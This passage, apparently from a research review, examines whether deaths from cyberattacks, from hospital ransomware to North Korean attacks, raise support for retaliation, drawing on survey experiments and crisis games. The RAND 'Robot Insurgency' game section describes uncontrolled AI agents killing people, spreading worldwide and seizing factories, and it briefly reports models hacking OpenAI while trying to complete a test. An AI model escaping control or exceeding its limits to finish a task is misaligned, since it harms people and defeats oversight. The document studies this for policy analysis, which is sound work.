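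When people did learn of a possible death, they often blamed the hospital. Kidd sued Springhill, which was far easier to take to court than anonymous hackers. Critics accused the Düsseldorf hospital of failing to update its software, though the hospital said it had installed the update as soon as it was available. After WannaCry, British auditors found that none of the affected NHS organisations had followed official advice to install a Microsoft update. This criticism is often fair, but it shifts attention from the attackers to the hospital's computers.

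The attackers were also usually criminals. Investigators linked the malware used in Düsseldorf to Russian groups, and Claims Journal describes the Synnovis attackers as a Russian gang. These links are a reason to accuse Russia of tolerating criminals, which is a much weaker accusation than ordering an attack. The Düsseldorf hackers dropped their ransom demand when they learned that patients were in danger, which suggests they were not trying to kill anyone. Governments have mostly left such cases to the police and tried to put diplomatic pressure on states that shelter the gangs. In November 2024 the United States and its allies raised ransomware attacks on hospitals at the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto.

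The Düsseldorf case also shows the risk of responding faster. For two months, Germany seemed to have a named victim and a Russian connection, and the state's justice ministry had publicly suggested that the attack had killed her. If German leaders had punished Russia then, they would have been responding to a death that German prosecutors later decided the hackers had not caused.

### When North Korea attacked hospitals

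The United States and Britain did not use military force in response to WannaCry, an attack carried out for the North Korean state. They publicly blamed North Korea in December 2017, seven months after the attack. The United States later charged a North Korean programmer and imposed sanctions.

WannaCry is a poor test of whether states would tolerate an attack on hospitals, because the malware spread by itself and the NHS was not a specific target. No official had identified a patient who died because of it. Britain could treat the episode as an expensive warning about old software, and the NHS got more money for new computers.

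The American charges of July 2024 are more revealing because this time the hackers allegedly chose hospitals deliberately. Prosecutors accused Rim Jong Hyok, an alleged member of a North Korean military intelligence unit, of taking part in ransomware attacks on American hospitals and other health care providers. They said the group used the ransoms to pay for spying on targets such as defence companies. The United States responded by indicting Rim and offering a reward for information about him.

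So the mild response to hospital ransomware cannot be fully explained by the attackers being private criminals. The US government believed that agents of a hostile state, North Korea, had put patients' lives at risk for money, and it still treated this as a crime. But North Korea is an unusual opponent. It has nuclear weapons and was already under heavy sanctions, so Washington had few other ways to punish it short of force.

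The prosecutors did not accuse Rim of killing anyone. Going by the American average, an attack on one hospital would cause less than one excess death among Medicare patients, so there may have been no death to charge him with. No government has yet had to respond to the death of a named patient whom another state's hackers clearly killed. It is uncertain whether voters would demand retaliation for one such death.

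### The position in late 2026

The American Hospital Association now calls attacks that disrupt care "threat-to-life" crimes, and McGlave and colleagues report that some people in law enforcement agree. The label may persuade police to give these cases more attention, but it still classifies them as crimes. Straw and colleagues go further, calling such attacks a central part of geopolitical conflicts and citing European Parliament reports on the hybrid war in Ukraine. That may be true of some recent attacks, but there is no evidence that a state ordered the attacks involved in the best documented deaths, in Düsseldorf, Alabama and London.

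Ransomware attacks on American health care providers more than doubled between 2016 and 2021. *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack* reports that nearly three quarters of the attacks on hospitals disrupted care. The mortality data end in 2021, and nobody has published a similar estimate of deaths for the years since. In July 2026 the University of Minnesota announced a study, led by Neprash, of attacks on rural hospitals and those that serve poorer patients (McDill 2026, *New study to examine the effects of ransomware attacks*). Rural patients may be in more danger because the nearest hospital still working is four to seven times farther away than for patients in cities.

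All of these estimates come from attacks that left other hospitals able to help. McGlave and colleagues found that neighbouring hospitals took in nearly all the displaced emergency patients. An attack on every hospital in a large region would remove that protection. Ransomware has already spread widely within a single company, affecting more than 200 American facilities in one attack in September 2020.

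If an attack hit hospitals treating 50,000 Medicare patients and the death rate rose by the same 1.27 percentage points, about 635 patients would die in addition to the 1,870 who would have died anyway. Chance would usually move the expected 1,870 by only about 40 in either direction, so statisticians could detect the increase within weeks, while the attack was still in the news. With no spare hospitals nearby, the number of deaths could be higher. But the government still couldn't identify which patients the attack had killed, and it would have to persuade the public that several hundred deaths among very sick people were an attack on the country.

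## Survey experiments on deaths and support for retaliation

In most survey experiments about hypothetical cyberattacks, deaths increase support for military force. It is less clear whether a lethal cyberattack provokes people as much as an equally lethal bombing, or how much they care about doubts over who was responsible.

### A derailed train

The best-known evidence for a lethality threshold is in *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation* (Shandler, Gross and colleagues, 2021). In October 2018 the researchers surveyed 1,848 people in the United States, Britain and Israel, and showed most of them an invented television report about an attack on a railway. The clips looked like breaking news from NBC News, Sky News or Israel's Channel 2, and used the same presenter and script apart from local details.

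The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five groups. Two groups saw a video report that an attack had derailed a train, killing seven passengers and critically injuring ten. One group heard that the attack was cyber, the other that it was conventional. Two more groups saw a report that attackers had stolen tens of millions of dollars from passengers' credit cards, again by cyber or conventional means. In the cyberattack reports, nobody had yet identified the attacker. The last group saw no video.

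Everyone then rated their support for cyber strikes and missile strikes, against military and civilian targets, from 1 ("not at all") to 6 ("absolutely"). The researchers combined the four ratings into one score.

| Average support for retaliation | United States | Britain | Israel | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal cyberattack | 3.24 | 2.55 | 3.98 | 3.26 |
| Financial cyberattack | 2.95 | 2.40 | 3.64 | 3.02 |
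| Lethal conventional attack | 3.21 | 2.80 | 4.23 | 3.42 |
| Financial conventional attack | 3.07 | 2.53 | 4.07 | 3.23 |
| No video | 3.45 | 2.61 | 4.23 | 3.33 |

The researchers adjusted these scores for politics, age, gender and other differences between the groups. Support was then 0.39 points lower after the financial cyberattack than after the lethal conventional attack, a gap that chance would almost never produce. It was 0.15 points lower after the lethal cyberattack, a gap that chance would produce about 8% of the time, above the usual 5% cutoff for statistical significance. Shandler and colleagues concluded that people want retaliation for a cyberattack as much as for a conventional attack, but only if the cyberattack kills someone.

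Deaths increased support for retaliation in this experiment, but this is not strong evidence of a threshold specific to cyberattacks. Such a threshold would mean that deaths increase support more after cyberattacks than after conventional attacks. In the adjusted figures, deaths raised support by 0.24 points after cyberattacks and 0.17 points after conventional attacks, a difference that chance could easily explain. The results fit a simpler pattern about as well, in which support is about 0.2 points lower if the attacker used computers and another 0.2 points lower if nobody died. On that reading, deaths make a cyberattack more provocative, as they do a bombing, but a lethal cyberattack remains slightly less provocative than a lethal bombing. In Britain and Israel, support was about 0.28 points lower after the lethal cyberattack than after the lethal conventional attack, and each gap narrowly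 missed statistical significance at the 5% level. Americans showed no such gap, but their answers did not differ reliably between any of the experimental groups.

The effect of deaths was also small. They raised support by 0.24 points, which is about 5% of the scale's range and about the same as the difference in support between people one step apart on a seven-point left-right political scale. Israelis scored 1.4 points higher than Britons after the lethal cyberattack, so country mattered far more than whether anyone had died. Average support after that attack was above the middle of the scale only in Israel.

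People who saw no video supported retaliation about as much as those who had watched a report of seven deaths. Shandler and colleagues explain that people who hear only of "an attack" imagine a very deadly one, and a follow-up experiment with 737 people backed this up. The explanation is reasonable, but it means that news of deaths did not raise support above what it would have been anyway. Support fell when people learned that hackers had only stolen money.

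### Anger

Shandler and colleagues think that seeing a cyberattack makes people want to strike back because it makes them angry. Watching a report of an attack raised anger by 0.66 points on another six-point scale, compared with watching no video, and each further point of anger went with 0.15 points more support for retaliation. Multiplying the two gives an estimated 0.10-point increase in support through anger. In the same test, neither anxiety nor people's sense of threat explained support for retaliation, although viewers were more anxious than angry.

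Anger seems to be only a modest part of the explanation. Overall, people who watched a cyberattack supported retaliation 0.31 points less than people who watched nothing, so anger only offset part of a fall in support. Viewers of the lethal cyberattack were only 0.39 points angrier than viewers of the financial one. At 0.15 points of support for each point of anger, that accounts for about a quarter of the difference that deaths made. Americans were much angrier than Israelis about the lethal cyberattack but supported retaliation less.

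It is also uncertain whether anger caused the support. The researchers could randomly assign the videos but not how angry people became, and people who already favour military force may get angry more easily.

### Cyberattacks and bombings with the same death toll

The main experimental evidence for a firebreak comes from *Escalation firebreaks in the cyber, conventional, and nuclear domains* (Kreps and Schneider, 2019). Kreps and Schneider had already described the experiment in an article on the political science site Good Authority. Almost 1,100 Americans, recruited online, each read about an attack on critical infrastructure in the United States. Schneider's 2018 slides, *Cyber and Cross-Domain Deterrence*, list nine versions, all involving a power plant. The attacker used cyber, conventional or nuclear means, and the result was economic damage, loss of life or nuclear fallout.

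When the attack killed thousands of Americans, 42% of respondents supported retaliatory airstrikes if it was a cyberattack, 55% if it was conventional and 62% if it was nuclear. If Kreps and Schneider divided their respondents evenly, only about 120 people read each version, so the margin of error on the 13-point gap between the cyber and conventional attacks would be about 12 points. The gap is probably real, but it could be much smaller or larger.

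Kreps and Schneider suggest several reasons for this firebreak. Cyberattackers are harder to identify. The deaths may come only after days without water or power, and there are no bombs to see. Respondents may also have been unable to imagine a cyberattack on the scale of September 11. If that is the main reason, the firebreak might not last beyond the first real attack of that kind, because people would no longer have to imagine one. If delay and invisibility matter most, the firebreak should last longer for a blackout than for a refinery explosion on live television.

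This may help explain why Shandler and colleagues found a smaller gap. The cyberattack in their experiment derailed a train, which kills at once and leaves wreckage to film, and their clips called it terrorism. Kreps and Schneider asked about an attack on a power plant, where the link between the hackers and the deaths may be less vivid. The terrorism label could make people angrier, but the public might not use it after a real attack. *Public Opinion and Cyberterrorism* (Shandler, Kostyuk and Oppenheimer, 2023) reports another experiment in the same three countries, in which people were reluctant to call a cyberattack terrorism when the attacker was unknown.

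How the researchers measured retaliation probably matters even more. Kreps and Schneider's figures are for airstrikes alone, while Shandler and colleagues combined support for missiles with support for cyber strikes. If people want to answer a bomb with missiles and a cyberattack with a cyberattack, the combined score could be the same for both, even though far fewer people would support firing missiles after the cyberattack. People do seem to think this way. *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace* (Leal and Musgrave, 2023) found that Americans generally support responding to a cyberattack in kind.

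Both findings can therefore be true. Deaths increase support for force after a cyberattack, as Shandler and colleagues found, but probably not to the level that the same deaths would produce after a bombing, as Kreps and Schneider found. The 42% who backed airstrikes after thousands of deaths from a cyberattack are still a large minority, so a president would have many supporters whether they chose to strike or to wait.

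### How much deaths add

*Assessing the public's threshold for war over cybersecurity* (Kreps and Das, 2017) reports the largest effect of deaths, from an experiment on 2,000 Americans. In the financial version, Russian hackers broke into several banks, and Americans lost $3 billion or $30 billion. In the lethal version, the hackers caused meltdowns at several nuclear power plants, and hundreds or thousands of people died of radiation sickness. Support for airstrikes against Russia was about 32 percentage points higher in the lethal version. About a third of all respondents supported airstrikes, which implies that roughly half did in the lethal version and a sixth in the financial one.

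The 32 points cannot all be attributed to the deaths, because nuclear meltdowns are also frightening in themselves and contaminate land for decades. Kreps and Das accepted that the two scenarios were very different but saw little way to avoid this, since an attack on a bank does not usually kill anyone.

The lethal version had no effect on support for sanctions or a retaliatory cyberattack. This suggests that deaths mainly change support for using conventional weapons. It may also explain why the effect was so small in the railway experiment, where half of the score came from questions about cyber strikes.

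The scale of an attack made little difference to Kreps and Das's respondents. Ten times the financial loss, or thousands of deaths instead of hundreds, raised support for airstrikes by only about four points, a difference that could be due to chance. This fits the idea that the first deaths matter much more than later ones. But it may only show that people who read about a single disaster can't judge whether it is a big one, whereas a government responding to 200 deaths would know that the toll was not 5,000.

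Leal and Musgrave made such comparisons easier by using a conjoint experiment. In this design, researchers randomly combine features such as the attacker, the target and the damage into many scenarios, then estimate how much each feature affects the responses. Respondents supported harsher retaliation as casualties rose and made the most drastic demands when many people died, according to The World's *Ladder theory part II* (2022). But they wanted about the same retaliation for billions of dollars of economic damage as for several deaths.

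That last result weakens the case for a lethality threshold, because it means people will support escalation without any deaths if the loss is large enough. It also shows how much survey answers can differ from what governments do. NotPetya did billions of dollars of damage, and no government responded with military force. Either voters cared less about a real attack than the survey suggests, or leaders saw no need to act on what voters felt.

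### Doubt about the culprit

Kreps and Das tested the effect of doubt about who was responsible by telling some respondents that Russia was "probably" behind the attack and others that it was "almost certainly" behind it. To their surprise, the wording made no appreciable difference. Support for sanctions, a retaliatory cyberattack and airstrikes each rose by about six points when both American political parties accepted the intelligence. Deaths had a far larger effect on support for airstrikes than the wording or the parties' agreement did.

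Other researchers have found that doubt about who carried out an attack considerably affects support for retaliation. In *Pick Your Poison*, Jardine and Porter (2020) found that it reduces support for the more severe kinds of retaliation, and they argue that it therefore helps keep conflicts from escalating. *Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024), which surveyed about 2,000 Americans, similarly found that people supported retaliation less when the government was less certain. According to Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024), a typical question in that survey asked people to choose between two situations, such as one in which intelligence agencies were 70% certain that China had attacked the United States and another in which they were 40% certain that Britain had.

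The difference may come from using numbers instead of words. People who see 70% next to 40% can easily tell that one case is weaker, while people who read only "probably" have nothing to compare it with and may conclude that Russia did it. This would be worrying, because public attributions usually use words. ESET and Dragos, for example, described their confidence about the attacks on Poland as "medium" and "moderate". After a lethal attack, a government might say "probably" in good faith, and most voters might treat the matter as settled.

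*Responding to uncertainty* (Hedgecock and Sukin, 2023) reached almost the opposite conclusion from Kreps and Das. The study varied the type of attack, its effects, and the certainty and timing of attribution. Certainty and timing mattered most, and support for retaliation was high regardless of the attack's scale. The study found no evidence that people respond to material consequences.

The two experiments produced conflicting results on whether deaths can make up for weak evidence. Kreps and Das found that deaths mattered far more than doubt, while Hedgecock and Sukin found that doubt mattered more than the harm. Different comparisons may explain part of the conflict. Kreps and Das also found little effect of scale when they compared hundreds of deaths with thousands, and their large effect came from comparing a nuclear disaster with a bank robbery. But that does not explain why certainty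 mattered so much in Hedgecock and Sukin's experiment and not at all in Kreps and Das's. A government could not safely predict whether the public would wait for better evidence after a lethal attack.

### Cadets and deniable attacks

In a newer experiment, *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, Sukin and Hedgecock (2026) asked 735 cadets at West Point, which trains US Army officers, about an attack in Somalia whose casualties were four American soldiers and eight Somali civilians. The scenario described either a cyberattack or an armed attack, carried out by the Iranian army, insurgents sponsored by Iran, or insurgents with no named sponsor. The cadets could choose military force, a cyber operation, sanctions or no response.

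The cadets were more likely to escalate after attacks that were easier to deny, such as cyberattacks or attacks by insurgents, but they preferred milder responses to these attacks. The higher likelihood of escalation depends partly on how Sukin and Hedgecock define it. They count an airstrike as escalation if it follows a cyberattack, but not if it follows an armed attack by the same group, so more of the possible responses to a cyberattack count as escalation.

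The milder responses are more informative because the casualties were the same in every version. They suggest that a firebreak may affect people with military training as well as the general public. But the cadets sometimes chose physical force in response to a cyberattack, so the firebreak was not absolute. Because casualties did not vary, the experiment cannot show how deaths affect the response.

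### Anger at the wrong target

Viewers of the railway clips were willing to support strikes even though nobody had told them who the attacker was. Shandler and colleagues explain this with the theory of vicarious retribution, which holds that anger can create a general desire to punish, and that people may direct it at someone who merely resembles the culprit or is connected to them. They cite Peter Liberman and Linda Skitka's research on American support for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Many Americans who wanted revenge for September 11 supported that war, although Iraq had not carried out the attacks.

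The railway experiment did not test this theory. Respondents considered striking "the attacker", whoever that was, so they never had to decide whether to punish a country that might be innocent. The survey that gave certainty as a percentage came closer to testing it. Respondents judged rivals more harshly than allies on the same evidence. At 50% certainty, they were more inclined to retaliate against China than against England, according to Georgia Tech.

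Some of this difference may be sensible, since bombing an ally by mistake would destroy a valuable alliance. But people may also be counting China's hostility twice. An intelligence agency that says it is 50% certain China was responsible has presumably already considered that China is more likely to attack than England. If voters then demand less evidence because China is a rival, they will support retaliation against an innocent China more often than the stated odds justify.

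The cadets also tended to suspect familiar enemies. Sukin and Hedgecock asked the 245 cadets who had read about insurgents with no named sponsor whether a state was supporting the insurgents, and 58% guessed that one was. Forty-four chose Iran, 29 chose China and 20 chose Russia. The scenario included no direct evidence against any of these countries, only the hint that the insurgents had come from outside Somalia.

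People who guess in a survey that a country was behind an attack may not demand war against it. But if a lethal cyberattack looked like the work of a disliked country, as an explosion at the Saudi refinery would have looked like Iran's, the government could probably win support for punishing that country easily. It would probably also struggle to persuade people later that someone else was responsible.

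### From survey answers to airstrikes

Leaders pay attention to public opinion. Kreps and Das argue that leaders may do so more than usual after a cyberattack, because they have no settled policy to follow and an investigation gives them time to learn what voters think. But leaders also know things that survey respondents do not, such as how many aircraft they might lose or what the enemy has threatened to do next. Officials in crisis games have to consider such consequences in a way that people answering an online questionnaire do not.

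Leaders can also influence the public. Shandler and colleagues advise governments that want to retaliate to emphasise public anger, and those that want restraint to calm that anger and engage with people's anxiety instead. If this advice works, what leaders say will create some of the demand for retaliation after a lethal attack. A prime minister who calls the deaths a tragedy under investigation may face less pressure to retaliate than one who calls them murder by a foreign power.

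Voters may also accept a response weaker than an airstrike. Shandler (2025), in *Cyber Conflict & Domestic Audience Costs*, found that even a minor cyberattack with little practical effect can satisfy people who expected strong military force. A government could hack back, claim to have acted firmly and avoid a war. This is less certain to work after several hundred deaths, because the families might see a few hours of disruption to an enemy's computers as an insult.

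A news clip is also a weak imitation of a crisis. Respondents to the railway survey watched one video, while a real attack would bring funerals, interviews with survivors and weeks of coverage. For ethical reasons, Shandler and colleagues excluded anyone who had experienced trauma in the previous two years, so they may have missed some of the people who would react most strongly. On the other hand, survey respondents risk nothing by choosing missile strikes. Some of Kreps and Das's respondents worried about escalation with a nuclear-armed Russia even though the attack was imaginary, and they would surely worry more if it were real.

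The researchers asked about retaliation straight after the clip, when anger should have been near its peak. Governments took more than six months to formally blame Russia's FSB for the attacks in Poland. Much of the anger over any deaths would probably have faded by then, so the survey answers are a better guide to the first few days after an attack than to the months that follow.

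## Crisis games in which a cyberattack kills

In a crisis game, players act as the officials who would respond to an emergency. They usually have to agree on a plan, so a player who proposes an airstrike may have to defend it to a colleague who thinks it would start a war. Players can also ask for information and think of options that no questionnaire would list. Researchers can study what the players wanted to know, which options they rejected and why.

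Games are a poor way to estimate how likely an outcome is. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, explains that a game can show that an action is plausible but cannot predict a real crisis, which also depends on chance and on who is in charge. Players may also be bolder than officials would be, because nothing real is at stake. When all 14 players in a game must agree on one plan, the game provides only one observation.

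### Twenty-six deaths in Los Angeles

The game closest to the question here is "Robot Insurgency". Smith and colleagues ran it four times at RAND, an American research organisation, over two months beginning in spring 2025. Each two-hour session required no preparation. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the national security adviser.

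Fifty people took part, in groups of 11 to 14. Seven were current or former principals, ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In one session all 11 players had worked in government, while in another nine of the 12 were junior analysts. Smith and colleagues do not report the recommendations of current and former officials separately, so it is unclear whether they were more cautious than the other players.

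In the first turn, a cyberattack of unknown origin hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. A fictional intelligence assessment reported similar attacks around the world.

All four groups discussed who was behind the attack, particularly whether China was involved. Players said that an attack by China would be an act of war. If a rogue AI was responsible, they would need China's help, and if terrorists were, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. Wrongly blaming China would therefore have damaged relations with a country whose help they wanted in both other cases.

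The players' reasoning supports the lethality threshold less than the phrase "act of war" seems to. They wanted to preempt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait, by responding assertively to China. They seem to have seen the cyberattack as a possible opening move in a larger war, and they might have said the same about an equally large attack that killed nobody. The game had no version without deaths, so it cannot show how much the 26 deaths mattered. The players also talked about rapidly mobilising forces, which is dangerous but short of firing missiles at China.

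### Acting before anyone knows who did it

Before the attack had been traced, players looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They wanted to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and prepare to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Smith and colleagues do not mention any player proposing to strike a state at this stage, even though the government in the scenario was considering military options against suspected states.

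This is mildly encouraging, because it suggests that officials can find useful things to do while investigators work. But players also said that if they were unsure whether more attacks were coming, they would be more likely to respond aggressively and to take disruptive preventive measures. A president might therefore be much less willing to delay retaliation if another city could be attacked than if the attack was over.

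They also wanted ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the crisis. That is reasonable but risky. If the United States sent ships towards Taiwan as a precaution while its officials were openly discussing Chinese responsibility for 26 deaths, China might conclude that the Americans had already decided to blame it.

The players had no quick way to find out who had built or owned an AI agent, or to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. They noted that most people with the necessary expertise worked for private companies, and that the government would depend on the owners of the affected networks for information. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable or whether the government could shut down only those.

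Two groups also discussed how the public would react, but mainly because they wanted to prevent panic. Smith and colleagues report no argument about voters demanding revenge. Without pressure from voters, players may have found it easier to wait than a real cabinet would.

### A culprit within a week

The second turn was set one week later. By then the government had confirmed that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun to take over factories. They did not communicate with anyone, and their motives were unknown.

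All four groups now wanted to attack the agents but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics over a wide area. All four also wanted to cooperate with China and thought a private channel to Beijing would help if it existed before such a crisis began. Players in one session pointed out that the agents had probably compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so governments might struggle to talk to each other.

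Players in the game learn who or what was to blame much faster than investigators and governments did after the attacks on Poland or the Triton intrusion. Deaths would speed up a real investigation, but perhaps not to a week. The players can also rely on the answer being correct. In a real crisis, one agency might blame an AI while another argued that China had built it or let it loose.

The second turn cleared China, so nobody had to act on the claim that a Chinese attack would be an act of war. That claim is easy to make when the culprit is hypothetical. In a harder test, the organizers would tell players that China was probably responsible, let another week pass without better evidence, and then ask them what to do.

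The design may also have made players unusually willing to suspect an AI. The research team deliberately emphasised the risk of losing control of one and chose many of the players for their experience or interest in AI policy. A treasury secretary in a real crisis in 2025 might not have thought of a rogue AI. They would be more likely to now, after the OpenAI hack described in section one. But according to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, the models responsible for that hack were trying to complete a test, which is easier to understand than agents that seize factories for no known reason.

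### Six games in which nobody answered the cyberattacks

Players showed much more restraint in older games without AI, even though they knew who had attacked them. Schneider's *What War Games Tell Us About the Use of Cyber Weapons* reviews six games that the US Naval War College held between 2011 and 2016, with 150 to 200 government experts and senior leaders as players. The opponent and the intensity of the crisis varied, but the enemy launched large cyberattacks in every game, and the American team never chose to respond to them. One player explained that "this is cyber—it's different psychologically."

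This looks like strong support for a firebreak, since some of the cyberattacks had "nuclear effects in allied countries". Schneider does not give a death toll, but the phrase suggests enormous damage. However, those attacks killed foreigners, and a president might react differently to the same damage in the United States. The crises also escalated into armed conflict, so the United States was often already fighting the attacker. A team that is bombing an enemy's bases may see little point in responding separately to its cyberattacks.

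Players were reluctant both to use cyber weapons and to respond to them. In five of the six games, they launched cyberattacks only after conventional weapons had caused destruction, and they were more willing to put forces on nuclear alert than to use cyber weapons. They feared that their own cyberattacks could lead to nuclear war, yet they let the enemy's pass without a response. This combination is odd, and Schneider finds the lack of response more puzzling than the fear.

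She suggests that the United States may feel strong enough to absorb a cyberattack, or that a new and invisible threat does not provoke the instinctive reaction that a physical one does. If the first explanation is right, a few dozen deaths might change little, because restraint would depend more on whether the attack had weakened the country. If the second is right, images of bodies could remove much of the restraint.

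In the remaining game, the leader of the American team used cyberattacks early against domestic and military targets, then launched a large conventional offensive. So one bold leader could change the outcome, and six games are too few to show how often that would happen. Even if teams in such games responded to cyberattacks 40% of the time, there would be about a 5% chance that none of the six did.

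### Green, Purple and a crisis without deaths

Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano, who helped compile the dyadic dataset, also found that people were reluctant to escalate. In the Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation?* (2019), they describe asking about 3,000 adults in the United States, Russia and Israel to advise a country called Green in a crisis with its nuclear-armed rival, Purple. Some versions of the crisis involved a cyber incident, and some allowed a cyber response. About 10% recommended escalation, from 5.5% of Israelis to 15.8% of Russians.

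The earlier version of the Green and Purple crisis was really a survey, but a later one was closer to a game. *De-escalation Pathways and Disruptive Technology* (2022) covers 400 people who worked through briefing papers modelled on those of the National Security Council. More than half were students, 100 were in the military and 40 worked on foreign policy in government. Only 20 of the 400 initially wanted to escalate. Neither version included reported deaths, so these results are weak evidence of how people would respond to a lethal attack.

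Jensen and Valeriano argue that cyber operations give leaders a way out of a crisis. Their evidence is mixed for a crisis in which the rival has already used cyber operations. In that crisis, 41 of the 100 players with cyber options wanted to de-escalate, compared with 44 of the 100 without them, but only 29 players with cyber options chose a combination of measures that scored above average for escalation, compared with 48 without them. The evidence is stronger for a crisis with no sign of rival cyber activity, in which 57 players with cyber options wanted to de-escalate, compared with 28 without them.

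Critics at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the US government, object that the studies were not designed to test whether cyber operations calm a crisis, so claims that they do are extrapolations. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* lists high stakes, time pressure and a real chance of war as three core features of a crisis. Someone reading about Green and Purple for the first time feels very little of any of these.

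### Threats to nuclear command

A cyberattack can frighten a government without killing anyone. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, ran a game with 580 players, about 71% of them American, in 115 teams. Each team led a nuclear-armed country whose neighbour had seized a disputed region and, in a later scenario, invaded. Some teams learned that the enemy could probably hack their nuclear command system and stop them from launching their weapons. Others learned that they could do this to the enemy, some learned both, and the rest learned neither.

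Players often said that their vulnerability made them more restrained, although many strategists had expected vulnerable teams to strike first, before they lost the ability to strike at all. No team used nuclear weapons in the milder scenario, and about 9% did in the invasion scenario. Every team that used them could hack the enemy's command system. Among teams that had this ability and no vulnerability of their own, 21% used nuclear weapons in the invasion. Teams' overconfidence in their own hacking seems to have been more dangerous than their fear of being hacked.

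Some vulnerable teams planned to let lower-ranking commanders launch nuclear weapons, or even to automate the decision, so that a hack could not stop them from retaliating. One team authorised its commanders to launch after a successful cyberattack on the command system, even if the enemy had not used nuclear weapons.

Such a cyberattack might not hurt anybody, so this team's threshold for retaliation did not depend on deaths. Only one team made this threat, and it was meant as a deterrent. But the example shows a limit of using deaths as a general threshold. A government may tolerate an attack that kills a few dozen civilians and still be ready to go to war over one that kills nobody but threatens its ability to defend itself.

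### Losing a drone or losing a crew

Lin-Greenberg's drone games are the best test of how deaths affect retaliation, although the attack in them is a missile strike, not a cyberattack. In the games, a fictional country called Katunia shoots down an American reconnaissance aircraft that is helping Katunia's neighbour, a US ally, in a territorial dispute. Lin-Greenberg randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams. Four teams heard that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone, and the other three heard that it was a crewed plane and that all four people on board had died. Each team had 30 minutes to write a plan for a senior commander.

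All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, and none of the four that lost a drone did. Seven teams is a tiny sample, but the split is unlikely to be luck. If three of the seven teams would have chosen strikes whatever they lost, the chance that they would be the three that lost a crew is one in 35.

The recorded discussions help explain the difference. Players who lost a drone joked about it, and one team agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator." Players in this group mostly chose diplomatic protests, fighter escorts or a show of force. Players who lost a crew spoke more angrily, but they spent more time on how to prevent further attacks and avoid looking weak. The crewed plane also cost about four times as much as the drone, but the teams that lost it never mentioned money.

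These teams considered sanctions and cyber operations but generally thought them too weak a response to the deaths of four American personnel, so they chose to use force. This counts against the idea that a government could respond to a lethal cyberattack only by hacking back. Still, the teams did not want a war, and they tried to use force in a way that Katunia might tolerate. One chose to strike a single missile site, and another picked aircraft hangars to limit casualties.

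Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers about a similar incident. They favoured a harsher response to the loss of a crewed aircraft than to the loss of an uncrewed one, even when the pilot had been captured or rescued. They seem to have seen an attack on a person as a different kind of act from an attack on a machine, even if the person survived.

If officials thought about cyberattacks the same way, an intrusion that nearly killed people might provoke them more than one that only destroyed equipment. The mild response to Triton suggests this does not always happen. But the Saudi workers never saw anyone shoot at them, and most of them probably learned of the danger only after it had passed, if at all.

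Deaths probably had a larger effect in the games than deaths from a cyberattack would. The players knew who had fired the missile, where it came from, and that it had killed four people on a military plane. The missile site was also an obvious military target that matched the attack. After a lethal cyberattack, there may be no such target, since the hackers could have worked from an office block in a capital city.

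Restraint over the loss of machines can also encourage attacks on them. In a separate game, Lin-Greenberg found that players may be more willing to shoot down a drone if they do not expect retaliation. MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* describes drones as adding new rungs to the escalation ladder, which gives states more ways to hurt each other without going to war. Cyberattacks on machinery may have done the same. An attacker used to destroying equipment without punishment could eventually kill someone by misjudging whether people are near it.

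### No game isolates the effect of deaths

None of these games compares a lethal cyberattack with the same attack without deaths.

| Game | Cause of the crisis | Deaths | Did players know the attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | Cyberattack on vehicles, robots and utilities | 26 | Only after a week |
| Schneider | Various crises with large cyberattacks | No toll given | Yes |
| *De-escalation Pathways and Disruptive Technology* | Territorial dispute, with or without a cyber incident | None mentioned | Yes |
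| Schneider and colleagues | Invasion, with or without a cyber threat to nuclear command | None from the cyber threat | Yes |
| Lin-Greenberg | Missile attack on an aircraft | None or four | Yes |

The Naval War College games are the best evidence here for a firebreak, and the drone games are the best evidence that deaths matter. The two results are compatible because the missile in the drone games killed the players' compatriots, while the worst cyberattacks in the other games hit allies. If a cyberattack killed many Americans on American soil, the deaths would be the strongest reason to use force, and the fact that it was a cyberattack would be the strongest reason for restraint. Of these games, only Robot Insurgency describes such an attack, and its players leaned towards an assertive response if a rival state was to blame.

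The Washington think tank CSIS (2025) has run three games that come close to the missing comparison. Players faced simultaneous crises at home and abroad. They agreed that recovery at home had to come first but disagreed about whether to retaliate sharply abroad. The researchers want to run more games that separately vary the death toll, the attribution and the strength of the opponent. They expect players to choose a strong military response only after many deaths, and to be held back more by fear of rapid escalation against a near-equal than against a weaker state such as Iran.

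That prediction is plausible but not yet confirmed. It also seems to conflict with Robot Insurgency, in which players wanted to be assertive towards China, America's strongest rival. One reason may be that no one was playing China, so Smith and colleagues' players could plan a mobilisation around Taiwan without an opponent announcing that Chinese forces were mobilising too. Lin-Greenberg's games had no opposing team either, which made them easier to compare but removed the enemy's response, probably what officials fear most.

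Most of the players in these games were also American. The United States has more military options than almost any other country, and its officials are used to considering them. A Dutch or Polish cabinet would have to ask its allies before it could seriously threaten Russia.

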